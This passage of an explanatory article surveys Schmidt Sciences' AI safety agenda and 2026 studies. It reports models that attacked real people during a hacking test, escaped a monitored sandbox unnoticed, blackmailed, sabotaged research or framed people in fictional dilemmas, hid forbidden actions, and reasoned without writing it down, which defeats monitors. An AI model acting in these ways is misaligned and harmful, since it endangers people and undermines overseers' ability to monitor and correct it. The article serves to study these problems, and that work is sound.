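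A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that it was in a benchmark, but during a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real.

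Researchers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model is, say, twice as bad in real use. They have to measure the effect separately for each model, and perhaps for each kind of test.

Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest way to find out whether it suspects a test, but the method is becoming less reliable. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could also work out that it is being tested and not write that down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster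 than they expected.

UK AISI also tested whether models could break out of a restricted computer environment while another program monitored their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. The 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its total. It therefore measures how well the model can evade this monitor, and is a poor guide to how often it would try.

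### Can "safety" be measured at all?

All of this assumes there is something definite to measure, but Schmidt Sciences concedes that there is no agreed set of safety properties. If "safety" is a label for many unrelated things, no single test could have construct validity for it.

One approach is to measure narrower properties separately. Schmidt Sciences took this approach in the applied part of the 2024 agenda, which listed accuracy, privacy, deception and misunderstanding what a user wants, among others. Doctors similarly measure blood pressure and cholesterol instead of "health". Vijayvargiya and colleagues divided their tasks into eight kinds of risk and found large differences between them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 28% of the tasks about spreading malicious content, but every model did so in at least 72% of the tasks about computer security. A company could not use an average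 of the two to decide whether to let the model manage its passwords.

Even these narrower properties can each include several distinct ones. Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 30% of tasks with a malicious user but in 86% of tasks where nobody meant harm. It was apparently much better at refusing bad requests than at identifying the dangers in innocent ones, so testing only refusals would have made it look fairly safe.

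Narrow measurements are still the best available approach because researchers can check each one against real use. But a developer deciding whether to release a model must also judge how much risk is acceptable and whether the tests have missed something important, and separate scores don't settle either question. In its 2026 agenda, Schmidt Sciences asks what evidence would justify relying on an evaluation in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and what would prove such an argument wrong. A safety case for a homework tutor could reasonably rely on different tests from one for an agent that runs a company's servers, so developers can make release decisions without first agreeing on a single definition of safety.

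## What else does the program want to know, and how has that changed?

A test can show that a model is unsafe without showing why, or how to fix it. In 2024, Schmidt Sciences mostly wanted better tests. By 2026, it also wanted to know why models misbehave, whether researchers can predict misbehavior, and how developers can change what models learn. Belinsky hasn't commented publicly on this shift, so the reasons on record come from Schmidt Sciences.

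### From testing models to correcting them

| | 2024 agenda | 2025 call | 2026 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests | In | In | In |
| New methods for making models safer | Out | In | In, except safeguards such as filters |
| Conventional formal verification | Out | Out, unless about inference-time compute | Not mentioned |
| Catastrophic risk | Out | Out, unless about inference-time compute | Partly in |
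| Interacting agents | In | Not mentioned | In |
| Policy and governance | Out | Out | Out |

In 2024, Schmidt Sciences declined to fund new safety methods such as better fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). But it expected the research to produce some remedies anyway, and expected them to matter more in later stages of the program. So at least part of the later change was planned from the start.

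Formal verification means proving mathematically that software always meets its specification. Schmidt Sciences doubted that conventional methods could prove anything important about the largest LLMs, and noted that ARIA, the British funder, already planned to support such work.

The program at first excluded catastrophic risk, which included help with biological weapons, hacking, and models that spread copies of themselves. It gave no reason. By 2026, Schmidt Sciences ruled out only direct tests of certain dangerous abilities that need security clearance or dangerous materials. It also asked whether several agents could combine to develop dangerous abilities that none has alone. It didn't explain this change either, but models had become much more capable in the meantime, which probably made these risks harder to leave out.

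The 2025 call was the first to accept remedies. Schmidt Sciences asked applicants to name the most critical safety problem or opportunity that inference-time compute had created, and to say how they would address it. One of its examples was whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers could study how faithfulness varies with the prompt, and whether more faithful reasoning makes a system safer in practice. Another example was whether intervening while a model is answering could disable its harmful abilities. The call also welcomed attempts to replicate recently reported problems.

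This call covered a single subject, so it doesn't show that the whole program had changed by March 2025. The 2026 agenda does show a program-wide change, and the reason for it. Schmidt Sciences considers existing methods insufficient because they often improve a model's behavior only on the surface, and the improvement disappears in unfamiliar situations. It also points out that flattery, deception and exploiting loopholes already occur in products people use.

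### What does the 2026 agenda mean by misalignment?

Misspecification is the more obvious source of misalignment. For example, training that rewards approval can produce flattery. But a model can also learn to seek approval even when every reward it received was deserved.

Suppose developers want a model to help people, and the users in training are all experts who approve only of correct answers. Helping people and winning their approval then earn the same reward, so the model could learn to do either, a problem called underspecification. The difference appears only when customers who can't spot mistakes use the model. A model that learned to help will point out the error in a customer's tax return, while one that learned to win approval may praise the return instead.

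Developers can deal with misspecification by changing the reward. That won't help in the example with the experts, where the reward was right every time. The developers would have to add training cases in which helping someone means displeasing them, or look inside the model to find out what it learned. Schmidt Sciences says the two problems occur together in practice, because developers use imperfect rewards and also leave gaps that models fill in unintended ways.

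Schmidt Sciences also asks when it is useful to say that a model has a "goal", meaning something it reliably steers toward. Researchers can use a stable goal to predict what a model will do in new situations, but if the model is only playing a role that the prompt suggests, a small change to the prompt could change its behavior completely.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional situation where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A stable goal shouldn't depend on a name, so at least some of the sabotage probably came from the role.

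### Can researchers predict misalignment?

The program wants to find warning signs, for example in a model's training data or internal workings, that would let developers forecast failures before release. It also wants to know whether risks grow smoothly or appear suddenly as models improve.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves. Schmidt Sciences cites this work in its 2026 agenda and asks what causes the effect, which is called emergent misalignment.

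Other researchers have since reproduced it in many models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it, then tested for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their score is the increase in bad behavior after training divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a model that misbehaved in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards rose 40 points out of a possible 80, which gives a score of 0.5.

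Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. The fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of the Qwen model than of the others, which may explain why it changed so little. The Ministral model became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might give somewhat different scores.

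They also found that a single overall measure can miss a problem. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to eight questions from the original research, so a developer who relied on those questions would have concluded that the training was harmless. But the models' discrimination score rose by 0.18.

Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona already present in the model, while others point to the intentions that the training data imply or to the training process itself. Until they settle this, developers can test for the misalignment after fine-tuning but can't reliably predict it from the model and the data.

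### Can developers change what a model learns?

Schmidt Sciences wants methods that control what AI systems learn, "not just what they say". The study of Claude is a good test of this aim because Anthropic's researchers compared several ways to correct the same fault. Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs on average across three fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

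The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar dilemmas. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

They got the same result with 28 times less data by using conversations in which a user, instead of the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

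The model trained on advice also did best in a broader safety audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on cases like the test can improve the test score without reducing misalignment elsewhere. Their advice data looked very different from the test, so its success is better evidence that the model learned something general. But this evidence is about behavior and doesn't show what the model learned internally.

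Anthropic also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% of runs, and improvements of this kind survived later training. OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that one model did about equally well on realistic tests whether it was trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. OpenAI calls these results early, and its model and documents were different from Anthropic's.

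Serious misbehavior has continued outside these experiments. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. The advice experiment shows that training can generalize well, but not how to make it do so reliably, so Schmidt Sciences' question is still open.

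### Can interpretability reveal deception?

Schmidt Sciences funds research that looks inside models to find out what they have learned, through a separate pilot program with grants of $300,000 to $1 million. In the pilot's call, Schmidt Sciences defines deceptive behavior as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. For example, a model is being deceptive if it represents the right date but gives another, and is only mistaken if it gets the date wrong because it never learned the right one. The definition also covers flattery, false confidence and leaving out relevant facts.

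The pilot focuses on deception because interpretability should have the greatest advantage there, since a deceptive model's words are a poor guide to what it represents. In a common technique called probing, researchers record a model's activations during honest and deceptive answers, then train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Schmidt Sciences considers this the best current method, but no detector yet works for all kinds of deception. Researchers also need a way to establish what a model represents as true, or they can't be sure that a probe detects deception and not, say, an unusual topic.

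Applicants have to show that their tools work better than methods that don't use a model's weights. This requirement is sensible because looking inside a model is worthwhile only if it reveals something that questioning the model doesn't. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a competition between red teams and blue teams, in which blue teams must find deceptive behaviors without knowing in advance what they are.

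The pilot also covers steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering it toward honesty reduced the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. On a separate honesty test, the steered model did better than the original model did before fine-tuning. Making the model more honest therefore removed at most about half of the misalignment, which suggests that tools that target deception won't be enough by themselves.

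Companies now want such tools too. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. That makes the pilot's subject more urgent, but the companies' interest weakens the argument that they will neglect it. University teams can still contribute by publishing tools for open models and testing the companies' claims.

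### Who can check a more capable system?

People can train a model by rating its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Amplified oversight is meant to help when they can't. For example, two models might argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides which is right. Researchers hope the judge can recognize a flaw when the opposing model points it out, even if the judge couldn't have found it alone. Another approach is to divide a hard problem into parts that are easy to check.

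Most work on these methods has been theoretical, but Schmidt Sciences thinks models are now capable enough for experiments. It wants to know when a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system and when this fails. In its 2026 call, it said it might group these projects to get results faster.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of bad answers, all three will miss only 0.1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and one question on the agenda is how to design oversight that copes with this.

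Anthropic had a problem of this kind with Sonnet 4. When its researchers used their usual rating model to choose training examples for the ethical dilemmas, the results were even worse than the drop from 22% to 15%. They think the rating model, like Claude, was poor at recognizing good behavior in those situations.

Schmidt Sciences also wants oversight to continue after release, so that people or weaker systems can check and limit what a more capable system does.

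### Are safe agents safe together?

In 2024, Schmidt Sciences asked what we could infer about a group of agents from proofs that one agent is safe. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) give some experimental evidence in *Aligning AI Teams*. With support from the Anthropic Fellows Program, they compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

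One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

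With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. But in recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams did only 3 points worse than single agents, while the other four models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from the team's results on another task.

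The main problem in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the whole program, notice that patients would die, and try to fix it. Differences in these behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The figure may be somewhat too high, because the model that labeled the behaviors knew how each run had turned out. Diffusion of responsibility was a weaker explanation for the news task.

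Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams of other models may need something different.

This remedy also requires one owner who can put an agent in charge. Two companies whose agents negotiate with each other have no shared manager. The joint call of June 2026 addresses this situation. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the call with up to $10 million in funding, and Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* excludes solutions that rely on a single owner.

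The partners named three papers as inspiration. In "Distributional AGI Safety", Google DeepMind considers the possibility that very advanced AI will emerge from networks of specialized agents instead of a single system. ARIA's "Scaling Trust" is about infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts without intermediaries. The Cooperative AI Foundation's "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" describes failures that require more than one agent, such as collusion and conflict.

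The call has four parts. Its first priority is realistic environments for experiments, because without them researchers can't easily compare results. The partners also want research on how groups of agents develop new abilities or become unstable, on infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and on ways to monitor and control these groups. Reputation systems are harder to make work for AI agents than for people, since an owner can replace an agent with a fresh copy if it gets a bad record.

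*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's page for the same call, adds an unusual requirement that applicants show commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem. The main program bases its case for philanthropy on the same argument, but its 2026 selection criteria don't include such a test.

### Is the agenda too narrow?

The 2026 agenda leaves out policy, safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, and most research on fairness. Schmidt Sciences gave no reasons for these exclusions that year. One could object that these topics matter at least as much to whether people can trust AI as the topics it includes. Schmidt Sciences partly answered this in 2024, when it called ethics, policy and governance "hugely important issues" that it and others would support through separate grants.

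The answer is reasonable for policy, which has other funders, but some technical remedies also need rules. If a group of agents needs someone in charge of safety and the agents belong to ten companies, the companies or a government must decide who that is. Researchers funded by the program could build the tools for such an arrangement, but a purely legal or political study of it would need other funding.

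Schmidt Sciences excludes work on fairness and bias unless it addresses the agenda's questions. A study of why training on insecure code makes models discriminate would probably qualify, but an audit of one company's hiring software probably wouldn't. This division makes sense for a program about general principles, though it doesn't help the people whom the hiring software rejects.

The exclusion of safeguards is harder to judge. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build filters, so a small philanthropic program can probably do more good elsewhere. But filters can protect people now, while the evidence on changing what models learn is still mixed. The best argument for including safeguards is probably that companies have less reason to publish research on when their filters fail. Schmidt Sciences does accept work on jailbreaks that contributes to a basic science of robustness,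 which could include some of this research.
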